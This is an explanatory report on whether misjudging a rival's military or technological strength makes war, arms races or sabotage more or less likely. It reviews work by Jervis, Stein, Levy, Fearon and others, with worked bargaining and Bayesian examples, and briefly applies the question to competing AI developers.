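# Whether misperceiving a rival's capabilities raises or lowers the risk of conflict

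## What it means to misjudge a rival's strength

Before a state fights, threatens, arms or settles, its leaders estimate the rival's strength, and they are often wrong. Scholars of international relations call this error misperception, and they have argued for more than half a century about how it affects the chance of war. Companies developing advanced AI, and the governments behind them, now face the same problem, since they too act on guesses about what a competitor can do.

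Most writers have treated misperception as a cause of war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, for instance, tied the outbreak of wars to excessive military optimism. But misperception may also prevent war. Van Evera (2018) made this point in *What Were They Thinking?*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, where he wrote, "Sometimes misperceptions prevent war". In his account, a state that doesn't know it is insecure may refrain from a war it would start if it knew the truth. He thinks errors raise the risk more often than they lower it, and that both false optimism about winning and false pessimism about one's own defences can raise it. According to *Crisis Initiation and Misperception* (1995), a game-theoretic study, a misperception can also keep an actor from starting a crisis, which benefits the would-be target. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argued that "fear, even unjustified fear,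 may make the world a little more tranquil", because leaders who exaggerate how easily a nuclear crisis could run out of control will stay further from the brink.

The political scientist Arthur Stein complained in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) that scholars often blame misperception for conflict but never credit it for cooperation. Misperception can lead to either, because the term covers errors about different things, in different directions, by actors with different options.

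### Capability and intention

An actor's capability is what it can do against a rival, and its intention is what it means to do. A misperception is a false belief about a rival, and in this report it concerns capability unless otherwise stated. An actor overestimates a rival when it believes the rival is stronger than it is, and underestimates it when it believes the rival is weaker.

The distinction between misjudging a rival's strength and misjudging its hostility matters because a state can make both errors at once. Jervis thinks wars are especially likely when a state underestimates an adversary's strength and exaggerates its hostility. The exaggerated hostility gives the state a motive to attack, and the underestimated strength gives it the confidence to do so. A single scale of "perceived threat" would hide this danger because the two errors would cancel out.

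*Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) provides the standard typology. It sorts the errors most relevant to war by whether they concern capabilities or intentions, and whether they concern the adversary or a third state that might join in, and it traces different routes from each to war. A state that underrates its adversary's forces becomes overconfident, and attacks or makes demands that it cannot enforce. A state that overrates them may try appeasement and invite further demands. Overestimating an adversary's hostility feeds spirals, in which each side's defensive measures frighten the other into further measures, and can prompt a preemptive strike. Underestimating it leaves a state unprepared, or too relaxed to attempt deterrence. Errors about third states distort all of these calculations, as when Germany expected Britain to stay neutral in July 1914.

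Levy reasoned that military capability is relative, so overestimating one's own army amounts to the same mistake as underestimating the enemy's. He therefore did not treat a state's view of its own strength as a separate category.

Capability also includes things that nobody can photograph or count, such as morale, leadership and doctrine (an army's ideas about how to fight). How much analysts misjudge capability depends a good deal on whether the definition includes them. Jervis and Stein both relied on a volume about intelligence before the two world wars, edited by the historian Ernest May, but summarized it in nearly opposite ways. Jervis reported May's view that before 1914 governments judged their adversaries' intentions better than their capabilities. Stein wrote that intelligence bureaus assessed capabilities quite well before both wars but misjudged doctrine and how the fighting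 would go. Much of this disagreement seems to disappear if doctrine counts as part of capability.

Recent failures look similar. According to National Intelligence University's *Fight Intelligence Failures* (2024), the United States detected the growing military strength of the group that became the Islamic State in 2013, but mostly missed the social breakdown that had sapped the Iraqi army's will to fight. It therefore misjudged the defender more than the attacker. In 2022 Western analysts misjudged the attacker, Russia. The historian Phillips Payson O'Brien argued that they overlooked Russian weakness because they focused on weapons and doctrine and ignored logistics, leadership and morale. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, disputes parts of his argument.

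### Being wrong and being unsure

Uncertainty is the spread of values that an actor thinks possible. An actor can be very uncertain without being wrong on average, or quite certain and badly wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. A single outcome can rarely refute a probability, and Stein points out that the absence of war does not show that Kennedy was wrong, because some chance of war did exist.

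Leaders can also be wrong about how much they know. According to the course text *Misperception*, the economist Christopher Blattman distinguishes leaders who overrate their own ability from leaders who underestimate the uncertainty about their power relative to an adversary's. Leaders in the second group may have a good central estimate of their relative power but be far too confident in it.

Uncertainty can lead to war even when nobody holds a false belief. In a simplified version of an example from *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019), two countries dispute a prize worth 1. Each keeps half unless one of them starts a war, which either can do alone. Each country is either sound (probability two-thirds) or has an exploitable weakness (probability one-third), and only the country itself knows which. Two sound countries have even odds against each other,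 while a sound country beats a weak one 65 percent of the time. A sound country's overall chance of winning is therefore 55 percent. If war costs it 0.1, fighting is worth 0.45, so it would rather keep its half. A weak country's prospects are worse. Both countries therefore expect to do worse by fighting than by keeping their half, and they base this on correct probabilities.

War can still break out. Suppose each country expects a sound rival to attack. Its own decision then matters only if the rival holds back, which only a weak rival would do. Fighting a weak rival is worth 0.65 minus 0.1, or 0.55, which is more than the half a country would get from peace. So a sound country attacks, as its rival expected. The game also has a peaceful equilibrium, in which neither kind of country attacks or would gain by attacking. Uncertainty therefore makes this war possible but not certain, and the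 outbreak of war alone does not prove that anyone misjudged the odds.

### The present balance and the trend

A state can judge a rival's current strength correctly and still misjudge its future strength. In the mid-1950s, American analysts had solid evidence of how fast the Soviet Union could build bombers. They assumed it would build as many as it could, and predicted a "bomber gap" in which the United States would soon fall behind. A predicted "missile gap" followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957. Soviet production fell far short of both forecasts because the forecasters had misjudged Soviet plans. Stein draws the lesson that any estimate of future capability contains an estimate of intentions.

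Stein reserves "misperception" for misreading the present and calls bad forecasts miscalculation. Levy also excludes false expectations about the future, though he grants that they may matter in their own right. Jervis uses the term broadly enough to include miscalculated consequences. His broader definition is more convenient here, provided we distinguish errors about the present from errors about the future, because the two can push a state in opposite directions. A state that believes it is weaker today has a reason to settle or wait, while one that believes it is stronger today but expects to lose its lead has a reason to attack before that happens. Jervis considers this second combination especially dangerous when the state is also pessimistic about diplomacy.

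### What counts as conflict

Misjudging a rival can lead to war, but it can also do harm well short of it. A threat can fail, so that the state that made it must either carry it out or back down. An arms race can begin or speed up. One side can sabotage the other's programme, by cyberattack or other means, even if neither wants open war. With AI, a belief about a rival can also help cause an accident without anyone attacking, if a developer skips safety work to keep up and its system then does serious damage.

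These risks need to be considered separately because the same error can raise one and lower another. A claim that misperception "raises the risk of conflict" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of conflict. For example, a government that overestimates its neighbour's army may drop a plan to invade but double its own arms budget, which makes war less likely and an arms race more likely.

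### When an error changes the outcome

In a 1982 article that he later expanded into a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate*, Stein argued that a misperception affects what happens only if the actor would have chosen differently with the correct belief. Much of the historical writing does not apply this test, which requires more than finding the error in the archives.

A hypothetical state wants a province that it values at 100. The neighbour that holds the province offers a settlement worth 40 to the state. The state would lose 30 in a war whether or not it won, so attacking is worth 100 times the chance of victory, minus 30. It therefore prefers war only if it puts that chance above 70 percent. The true chance is 50 percent, but its generals underrate the neighbour's army and report 80. By their estimate an attack is worth 50, so the state goes to war. An attack is actually worth 20, so the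 state would have accepted the settlement if the generals had reported the true chance.

Now suppose the neighbour offers a settlement worth only 10. The state attacks whenever it puts its chance of victory above 40 percent. Both the generals' estimate and the true figure are above that, so the mistake, though the same size as before, doesn't affect whether there is a war. If the generals instead overrated the neighbour and reported a 20 percent chance of victory, the state would expect to lose 10 by fighting and would accept the poor offer, so the error would prevent a war. An error matters when it moves the state's estimate across the point at which its choice changes, so a small error near that point can matter more than a huge one far from it.

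Stein himself worked with beliefs about the other side's preferences. In game theory, an actor has a dominant strategy when one course serves it best whatever the other side does. Misjudging the other side's preferences can surprise such an actor but cannot change its choice. His example is the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940–41. In the reading he adopts, each government most wanted the other to surrender, and each preferred war to compromise. President Roosevelt wrongly believed that Japan would give way, but he would have stood firm even without that belief.

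When a state's choice does depend on its rival, Stein identified two errors about the rival's strategy that produce an otherwise avoidable war. A state that would answer restraint with restraint may mistake a like-minded state for an aggressor. Or an opportunist, which pushes wherever it expects the other side to yield, may wrongly expect a rival to yield, as Germany may have done with Britain in July 1914. Other errors keep the peace. Stein suggests that if the United States was not truly ready to go to war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the Soviet leaders withdrew them because they wrongly believed it was.

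Stein concluded that misperception creates conflict only in a narrow range of situations. Levy raised two objections, and both seem sound. First, states may often find themselves in those situations even if the range is narrow in theory, and Stein's analysis does not count how often they do. Second, a state's preference for war over settlement already depends on its chance of winning and on the expected costs, so a study of preferences mixes intention with capability. The test can therefore apply to errors about strength, as in the invented case above.

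The test is also limited because it gives each side only two options, to concede or to stand firm. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, while the balance favoured them. War would have come either way, but their error changed when it began and how much harm it did, and the test leaves out both of these important effects. For 1914, Jervis's answer depends on which belief is corrected. Understanding the strength of the defence might not have changed the July crisis. But he thinks that if the governments had foreseen four years of slaughter, they would have preferred concessions to a general war.

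Jervis also denies that every war must involve a misperception. The loser of a war has not necessarily miscalculated. A state that judges its chances correctly may still fight for honour, for domestic political reasons, or to impress third countries with its resolve. It may also accept poor odds because it has much to gain and defeat would be little worse than the concessions needed to avoid war. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Its leaders went ahead because they saw their military position deteriorating and a chance to gain influence over their neighbours. Japan won, but a defeat would not have shown that its leaders had misjudged the odds. By one count that Levy cites, the side that started the war lost it in 30 to 35 percent of interstate wars since 1816, and some of those losers may have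 judged their chances correctly. Jervis still holds that misperception accompanies almost every war. Whether it caused a given war is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on whether historians judge a belief by what the fighting later revealed or by what its holders could have known.

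## How states estimate a rival's strength and why they err

Government analysts usually start estimating a rival's strength with what they can count, such as ships, soldiers, budgets and steel output. They then infer how well the troops would fight, how much of the equipment works, and what the rival is building in secret. Finally, they combine these estimates to forecast who would win a war. They can make errors at every step, and the rival causes some of them on purpose.

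### Counting forces, money and industry

Military spending is an imperfect guide to a rival's strength because it measures what a state puts into its forces, which may differ a good deal from the capability it gets. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Kitchen (2026) notes that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all raise spending without adding capability. An analyst who relies on spending will therefore overestimate a wasteful rival, and may underestimate one that bought its weapons years ago, because current budgets leave out existing stocks.

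Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, has similar problems. When Nigeria updated the basis of its statistics in 2014, its reported GDP rose by 89 percent overnight. Kitchen points out that the country's estimated strength would also have nearly doubled under many formulas for national power.

GDP also doesn't subtract what a country must spend to keep going. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, proposed subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets, and argued that gross figures hide the weaknesses of countries such as China. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 100, but one must spend 80 to feed, police and care for a huge population, while the other needs only 50. The first has 20 left for a contest with a rival, and the second has 50. Gross figures therefore tend to overstate the strength of populous countries.

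Scholars often combine several measures into one index. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, listed nine components of national power, including intangible ones such as national morale and the quality of diplomacy. Most indices include only what researchers can measure. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, the most widely used index is the Composite Indicator of National Capability. It averages a country's share of the world total in six categories: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. To compare two states, researchers calculate a capability ratio by dividing one state's score by the sum of both. A state with 6 percent of world capability facing one with 2 percent has a ratio of 0.75.

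This ratio is a very poor guide to who prevails. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They then applied machine learning to the same underlying data and produced a measure that did better by an order of magnitude. So the raw counts contain useful information, and much of the problem is how the standard ratio combines them. Kitchen similarly complains that designers of power indices in general choose the weights more or less arbitrarily.

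Neither result shows how well governments predict outcomes. Carroll and Kenkel fitted their measure to disputes that had already happened, whereas a government must judge a dispute before its outcome is known. The sample may also make any measure of strength look less accurate than it is. Obviously weaker states often give way before a dispute begins, so the disputes that do occur will include many whose outcomes were hard to predict. Still, Lindley and Schildkraut also found that relative power is often a poor predictor of the outcomes of wars.

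### Inferring what nobody can count

Analysts can judge a rival's skill and readiness only indirectly, for example by watching its exercises or studying its last war. But a government can stage an exercise for show, and the last war may have been against a very different enemy. As a result, estimates of a single rival can be too high in some respects and too low in others. Jervis recounts that before the Second World War, few people expected Germany's fast armoured attacks to defeat France, yet governments greatly overestimated the effects of strategic bombing. The British also overestimated how vulnerable the German economy was, partly because they thought it was already stretched to its limit.

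Secret programmes are even harder to assess, because the analyst must judge whether one exists at all. Suppose satellite photographs of a rival show a large guarded building with its own power supply, which might house a secret weapons programme or something harmless. Before seeing it, the analyst put the chance of a programme at 10 percent (the prior). She thinks a state with a programme would show a sign like this 80 percent of the time, and a state without one would show it 20 percent of the time (the false-alarm rate).

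Among 1,000 rivals like this one, 100 would have a programme, and 80 of those would show the sign. Of the 900 without a programme, 180 would show it too. That makes 260 rivals showing the sign, of which 80, or 31 percent, have a programme. After seeing the photograph, the analyst should therefore triple the estimate from 10 percent to about 31 percent, but the rival still probably has no programme.

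Bayes' rule gives the new odds of a programme as the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the sign's rate in states with a programme to its rate in states without one. Here the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so the new odds are 4 to 9. The table shows the chance of a programme given the sign for different priors and false-alarm rates, with the sign's rate in states with a programme fixed at 80 percent.

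| Prior chance of a programme | False-alarm rate 2% | False-alarm rate 20% | False-alarm rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 82% | 31% | 15% |
| 50% | 98% | 80% | 62% |

A colleague with a prior of 50 percent would finish at 80 percent, so he and the analyst would reach opposite conclusions from the same photograph without either reasoning badly. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless states that have a building like this, matters just as much. If that rate is 50 percent but the analyst thinks it is 2 percent, she will report 82 percent when the evidence supports 15. Analysts probably know this rate poorly because they rarely see inside the harmless buildings.

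A second report of equal quality would raise the estimate from 31 to 64 percent if it were independent of the first. But if both reports come from the same informant, the second adds nothing, and an analyst who counts it separately will overestimate the rival's strength.

The rival can also weaken the evidence by hiding its programme. With the original figures, finding no sign should lower the estimate from 10 percent to about 3. If concealment is so good that a state with a programme shows the sign only 20 percent of the time, the sign is equally common in states with and without a programme, and neither finding it nor missing it should change the estimate. How much an analyst should lower her estimate when a photograph shows no sign therefore depends on how well the rival hides its programme, which she also has to guess.

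### Turning the parts into a forecast

A list of forces and skills isn't enough to predict who would win. Combat models estimate the outcome by giving each side's forces a score and multiplying it by factors for circumstances. Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and military historian, used a factor for surprise that ranged from 1.10 for minor surprise to 2.20 for complete surprise. According to The Dupuy Institute, the research organization he founded, he set these values by judgement and never checked them against his own data, although the institute's president later ran substantial tests.

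Two planners who agree about both sides' forces can still disagree about who would win if only one of them expects the attack to come as a complete surprise. Suppose an attacker's strength is scored at 100 and a defender's at 120. Minor surprise raises the attacker's score to 110, which is still below the defender's. Complete surprise raises it to 220, almost twice the defender's.

A government may also win battles without getting the political result it wants. The United States was much stronger than North Vietnam and still did not achieve its aims. Kitchen thinks decision-makers often judge their position correctly but misjudge what they can do with it, because they underestimate the opponent's will and ability to innovate. He recommends war games and other simulations in which people play the opposing sides. Repeating a simulation can show whether a strong but less committed state gets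 distracted while a weaker one keeps returning to the issue. He also favours net assessment, in which analysts use many separate studies to diagnose a competition over time instead of reducing it to one score.

States have no reliable way to check the estimates these methods produce. Jervis argues that only war can determine the true military balance. An analyst may work for decades without learning whether an estimate was right, so bad methods can stay in use for a long time.

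### Why a rival hides its strength or shows it off

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why governments that disagree about who would win a war often can't compare what they know and settle accordingly, even though a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it, because a state that seems stronger can get a better deal. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears, so it may not believe even a truthful claim.

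Proof of a state's strength would convince a rival more than a claim would, but revealing it can destroy the state's advantage. In Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904, Russia's leaders were far more confident of beating Japan than Japan's own estimates warranted. Japan could hardly correct them by explaining how it planned to fight, because doing so would have helped Russia prepare.

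The problem is worst for what the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long call clandestine capabilities. The Saltzman Institute's description of their research project, *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, defines these as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. A state that reveals such an asset invites countermeasures, but if it keeps the asset secret, its rival can't take it into account and so isn't deterred by it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet device that would destroy all life fails to deter an attack because the Soviet government has not yet announced it.

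Most earlier scholarship held that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that long peacetime competition can give them one, because a state may want political benefits from its strength without fighting. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate it, and so would not lose its only means of doing the job, and if it is unclear whether the adversary could counter it effectively. Their case is American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War.

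If states display the capabilities they can safely expose and hide irreplaceable ones that an adversary could easily counter, a rival that looks only at what is displayed will get a skewed picture. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes a large underestimate of this general kind. Both during and after the Cold War, the United States became much better at tracking missile submarines and mobile land-based missiles than most analysts believed. Analysts had long assumed that these weapons were very hard to find. Soviet intelligence did not necessarily make the same error.

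Displays generally raise a rival's estimate of a state's strength, and can raise it too far. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken recommends choosing what to reveal partly for its effect on the competitor's spending. A state might disclose just enough about a new system that a competitor, only partly understanding it, pays for expensive countermeasures. Concealment generally lowers a rival's estimate, but a rival that knows it is missing something may assume the worst and overestimate instead.

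### Why states arm in secret when secrecy can lead to war

Concealment creates a risk of war even when no particular weapon depends on secrecy. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed this in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), with a model in which states choose how much to arm, cannot see each other's choices, and then bargain. In the model, a state gains by being unpredictable about its arms, even though the resulting uncertainty might lead to a war neither side wants.

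A simple example with invented numbers shows the logic. State A can secretly arm at a cost of 10. State B then offers A part of a prize worth 100, and A either accepts or fights. After losses from war, fighting is worth 55 to A if it has armed and 25 if it has not. Fighting an armed A is worth 35 to B.

If B were sure that A had armed, it would offer 55 and avoid the war. But then A could skip the weapons, save 10 and still collect 55. If B were sure that A had not armed, it would offer 25. Then A would do better to arm in secret, reject the offer and fight, which would leave it with 45 after paying for the weapons. So B can't be sure whether A has armed, because A would want to do the opposite of whatever B expected.

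The only stable pattern is for A to arm three times out of four and for B to make the low offer one time out of three. B is then indifferent between its two offers because each is worth 45 to it on average, and A is indifferent between arming and not arming. War occurs when B makes the low offer to an armed A, which happens a quarter of the time. B correctly believes there is a 75 percent chance that A has armed, so here too war breaks out without a misperception.

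In this example, an armed A gains nothing by proving its strength and preventing the war, because it gets 55 whether it settles or fights. An unarmed A has a strong reason to hide this, since it would receive only 25 if B knew. If B could see whether A had weapons, A would arm, B would offer 55, and there would be no war.

### Errors that begin at home

Even without deception, governments' own habits distort their estimates. Military planners often prepare for the worst plausible case, which makes sense when a missed threat could be fatal and a false alarm only costs money. But the errors multiply when an estimate combines several cautious assumptions. Suppose a planner estimates a rival's missile force from the number of missiles, the share that work and the damage each would do, and sets every figure 20 percent above the best estimate. The total is then 73 percent above the best estimate.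 If each figure had a one-in-five chance of being at least that large, and the chances were independent, all three would be that large only once in 125 cases. The total may be useful for planning, but it becomes an overestimate when someone gives it to a leader as the most likely figure. The missile gap of the late 1950s grew partly from such assumptions.

Armed services may also gain from a large threat. Van Evera notes that militaries must justify asking society for a great deal of money, and that officers have only one possible employer. These motives push peacetime estimates of the rival upwards, and militaries are persuasive because they hold most of the relevant information and enjoy great prestige. Once a war begins, he thinks, militaries tend towards optimism instead. He also lists "conquest is easy" among the beliefs that militaries sometimes spread, which leads a government to underestimate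 a defender.

Van Evera concedes that the theory doesn't fit many militaries, perhaps most, and that American military leaders were markedly less hawkish than civilian policymakers from about 1980 to 2003. Overestimates can also arise when no military service's budget is at stake. *What Is Power* (2009), an essay in The American Interest that is sceptical of academic measures of power, claims that scholarship in this field exaggerated Soviet strength for more than forty years and failed to foresee how fast the American-led coalition would beat Iraq in 1991. The claim is sweeping for such a large and varied literature, but both examples involve overestimates of an American adversary.

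Organizations also avoid learning about their own faults. Van Evera's notes include the hypothesis that organizations weaken or destroy the units that evaluate their performance. An army that does this will overrate itself and so, in effect, underrate the enemy. A military service can therefore exaggerate the enemy's numbers when it asks for money and still be too confident about how its own troops would do in battle.

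Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks and acts as one's own side would, and it can lead analysts to overestimate or underestimate the rival. During the Cold War, British and American naval analysts looked at what new Soviet warships could do and inferred that the Soviet Union would use them for the same strategic ends as Western navies. An analyst who assumes that a rival maintains its tanks as carefully as his own army does will overestimate a rival that neglects them. He may underestimate a rival that has found a new way to use its tanks, because he looks for the methods he knows. Van Evera mentions a related tendency to see other states as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than they are, which would usually lead to overestimates.

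Leaders are slow to absorb facts that clash with what they already think, so they tend to underestimate a rival that is growing stronger and overestimate one in decline. National myths can also distort estimates. A myth that the neighbours are inferior encourages people to underestimate their strength, while a myth that they are dangerous mainly leads people to overestimate their hostility. A population that believes both myths will make both errors, a combination that Jervis considers especially likely to lead to war.

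Leaders also bias estimates when they want to hear that victory is possible. Jervis suggests that if they see no acceptable diplomatic settlement and expect their military position to worsen, they may exaggerate their chance of winning now, because this gives them a way out of an intolerable dilemma. Advisers who notice what a leader hopes to hear have a reason to say it. The leader then underestimates the rival while deciding whether to attack.

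It is hard to tell from the record how often this happens. Japan's leaders in 1941 overestimated their chances because they wrongly believed that the United States would fight a limited war and accept losing it. Jervis thinks they might have attacked even without that belief, because they saw giving up their domination of China as close to national ruin. The evidence about what leaders believed in 1914 conflicts. The governments seem to have been optimistic about the outcome, but a quantitative analysis of their internal memoranda found pessimism. Jervis notes problems with the method of that analysis. He also warns that leaders may state beliefs they do not hold, or form beliefs to fit what they have already done.

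## Underestimating a rival: when no settlement satisfies both sides

In 1973 Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". According to a review in Kirkus Reviews that year, he described war as "a dispute about measurements" of power and thought that peace comes when the two sides roughly agree about their strength. He also argued that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace more reliably than an even balance, contrary to the common view. This is presumably because an imbalance leaves the two sides less to disagree about.

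Blainey thought that most nations were too optimistic when they entered their wars. According to the summary in the Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War*, the leaders on each side expected to win, which was impossible for both. At least one of them must therefore have underestimated the other. Scholars now call it mutual optimism when each side expects to do better by fighting than by settling.

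This account is incomplete because it doesn't explain why the two governments found no deal that both preferred to fighting. A state that overrates its army might still accept a good enough offer, and both sides lose something in any war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) provides the standard model for this question.

### How far apart the two estimates must be

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the war costs each side 10. Both governments put A's chance of winning at 0.6. A then expects a war to bring it 60 minus 10, so it will accept any settlement that gives it at least 50. B expects 40 minus 10, or 30, so it will let A have up to 70. Any share for A between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than a war.

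The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Here it is 20 wide, which is the joint cost of the war. If the two states settle, they save that 20 and can divide it between them.

Now suppose they disagree, with A putting its chance of winning at 0.75 and B putting it at 0.5. A insists on at least 65, but B will concede at most 60, so no deal exists. If instead A puts its own chance at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.7, each side rates the other's chances higher than the other does. A will accept as little as 40 and B will concede as much as 80, so the range of possible deals doubles in width.

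| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 65 | 60 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 40 | 80 | 40 to 80 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 70 | 90 | 70 to 90 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 70 | 65 | none |

Let *a* be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and *b* be B's estimate of A's chance. A accepts nothing below 100*a* − 10, and B concedes nothing above 100*b* + 10. In general, no deal exists when A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, which happens when *a* − *b* is greater than 0.2, the joint cost of war as a share of the prize.

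Two states can both be too optimistic and still settle. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, both would accept any settlement that gives A a share from 55 to 60. Neither error has to be large to prevent a deal, because the two add up. If A's true chance is 0.6, no deal is possible when A overestimates it by 0.12 and B underestimates it by 0.1. If B judged the odds correctly, A would have to overestimate its chance by more than 0.2 to rule out a deal.

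An error that both sides share doesn't narrow the range of settlements both would accept. Suppose A's true chance of winning a war is 0.6, but both governments believe it is 0.8. They can still avoid war by agreeing on a share for A between 70 and 90. The mistake hurts B, which would have fought rather than concede more than 70 if it had known the true odds.

For the same reason, correcting one side's belief can cause a war. Suppose both governments put A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.55, and B's intelligence service then discovers the true figure. B will now concede no more than 65, while A still insists on 70, so no settlement satisfies both. B could make a deal possible again by convincing A of the true figure, but states have reasons to exaggerate their strength, so A may not believe it.

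A deal can also be hard to reach when the range is narrow but not empty. If the prize could be divided only into quarters, a range from 55 to 60 would contain no possible settlement. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, France and Prussia disputed which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be split between candidates. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. But he suggests that private information may be harder to overcome when the range is small. An underestimate may therefore make war more likely even when it leaves some deals possible.

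Japan's army thought it had an even chance of winning when it attacked Russia in 1904. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win. If that meant 90 percent, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chances differed by 40 percentage points. A deal acceptable to both would then have existed only if the war's joint cost was at least 40 percent of the value of what was at stake. During 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions.

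Japan had better intelligence and a more accurate view of the task, so this gap came mostly from Russia's underestimate. The Russians also believed that Japan would not dare to attack, and a government that sees no risk of war has no reason to make concessions to avoid one, however the fighting might go.

### Demanding more than a strong rival will concede

A state can also cause a war by asking for too much when an acceptable settlement exists. Fearon studied this with a game in which one state makes a single demand and the other accepts it or fights. In his main version, the first state is unsure how much the second minds the costs of war. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, used a version in which the first state is unsure of the second's military strength.

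Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4. The prize is still worth 100, and each side still loses 10 if they fight. A weak B expects 20 from a war (30 minus 10), so it will concede up to 80. A strong B expects 50 (60 minus 10), so it will concede only up to 50.

A can ask for 50, which both kinds of rival would accept, or for 80, which only a weak B would accept. A strong B would fight instead, and that war is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to A. If A puts the chance that B is weak at *w*, asking for 80 is worth 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 50*w* on average. This is more than 50 when *w* is above 0.4, so A then asks for 80 and risks war.

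An error about B changes the outcome when it moves A's estimate across this threshold. Suppose only 30 percent of the rivals A might face in such a dispute are weak. If A knew this, it would ask for 50 and there would be no war. If A underestimates its rivals and believes 60 percent are weak, it asks for 80, and 70 percent of such disputes end in war. A also does worse, because asking for 80 yields only 45 on average, less than the 50 it could have had.

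Now suppose 60 percent of the rivals are weak. If A knows this, it asks for 80 and accepts a 40 percent chance of war. If A overestimates its rivals and thinks only 30 percent are weak, it asks for 50 and gets it. This error prevents every war that the correct estimate would have risked, but A gets 10 less than the 60 it would have averaged by asking for 80. If A instead believed that 90 percent were weak, it would still ask for 80, so the error would have no effect.

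The threshold equals the joint cost of war divided by the sum of that cost and the difference between what A can expect to win from a weak rival and from a strong one. Here it is 20/(20 + 30), or 40 percent. If war cost each side 30 instead of 10, A would gamble only if it put the chance of weakness above two-thirds. A state that expects war to cost little therefore needs much less evidence of weakness before it makes a dangerous demand, and underestimating a rival often leads a state to expect this.

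Even a correct estimate can lead to war here. If A correctly puts the chance that its rival is weak at 60 percent, war then depends on whether the rival is in fact weak, which A can't know in advance. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) concluded that private information and the other conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

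Blainey's claim also needs qualifying, because war can occur even when the two sides agree completely about their relative strength. Suppose both know that the odds are even. War would cost A 10, while B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and only B knows the figure. B will always concede 50. Each further point A demands adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance that B will fight. Under Fearon's model, A demands 65 and accepts a 37.5 percent chance of war. A knows B's capability exactly and is uncertain only about B's willingness to bear the costs.

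### Whether rational states can fight because both are optimistic

Blainey thought the optimism came from national moods with little basis in fact. Fearon lists two other reasons governments might disagree about who would win. War is complicated, so experts with the same information may reach different conclusions. Each government may also have private information, such as its own war plans.

Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational source of disagreement. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should reach the same conclusions about an uncertain event. But private information makes optimism harder to sustain, because each government knows that its rival has secrets too. If A expects to win and then sees that B is also ready to fight, A should consider that B may have information A lacks.

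Some theorists have argued that this reasoning rules out wars of mutual optimism altogether. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) describe a thought experiment they published in 2007, in which war occurs only if both sides choose to fight and either side can always have a settlement instead. They expected that if mutual optimism could ever produce war, it would do so under these conditions, but they proved that war never occurs. When both sides are willing to fight, each should conclude that it has underrated its opponent or overrated itself. Economists have similarly shown that two rational people can't both knowingly expect to gain from the same bet on a risky asset.

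Slantchev and Tarar replied that the thought experiment produces peace because it unrealistically lets one state impose a fixed settlement on the other by choosing to negotiate. In one of their examples, with payoffs on a scale of 100, two states have even odds of victory and war would reduce each one's payoff by 25, so fighting is worth 25 to each. The settlement gives one state 80 and the other 20. The state with 20 would rather fight, but its opponent can impose the settlement by negotiating. There is no war even though neither side is uncertain about anything, so the absence of war is little evidence about optimism.

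They also think the comparison with trading fails. A trader who is willing to bet reveals confidence, because one who expected to lose would stay away, but a state that prepares to fight may be confident or may be bluffing to get better terms. Its rival can't simply infer its strength from its behaviour, and the only convincing signals usually carry some risk of war.

In their own model, the game of the risky demand, they call the state making the offer (A) optimistic when it thinks its opponent (B) is likely enough to be weak that a risky demand is worth making. They call B optimistic when it really is strong. War occurs when, and only when, both are optimistic. They regard war in this game as a joint product because A could have avoided it by asking for less, and B by giving way.

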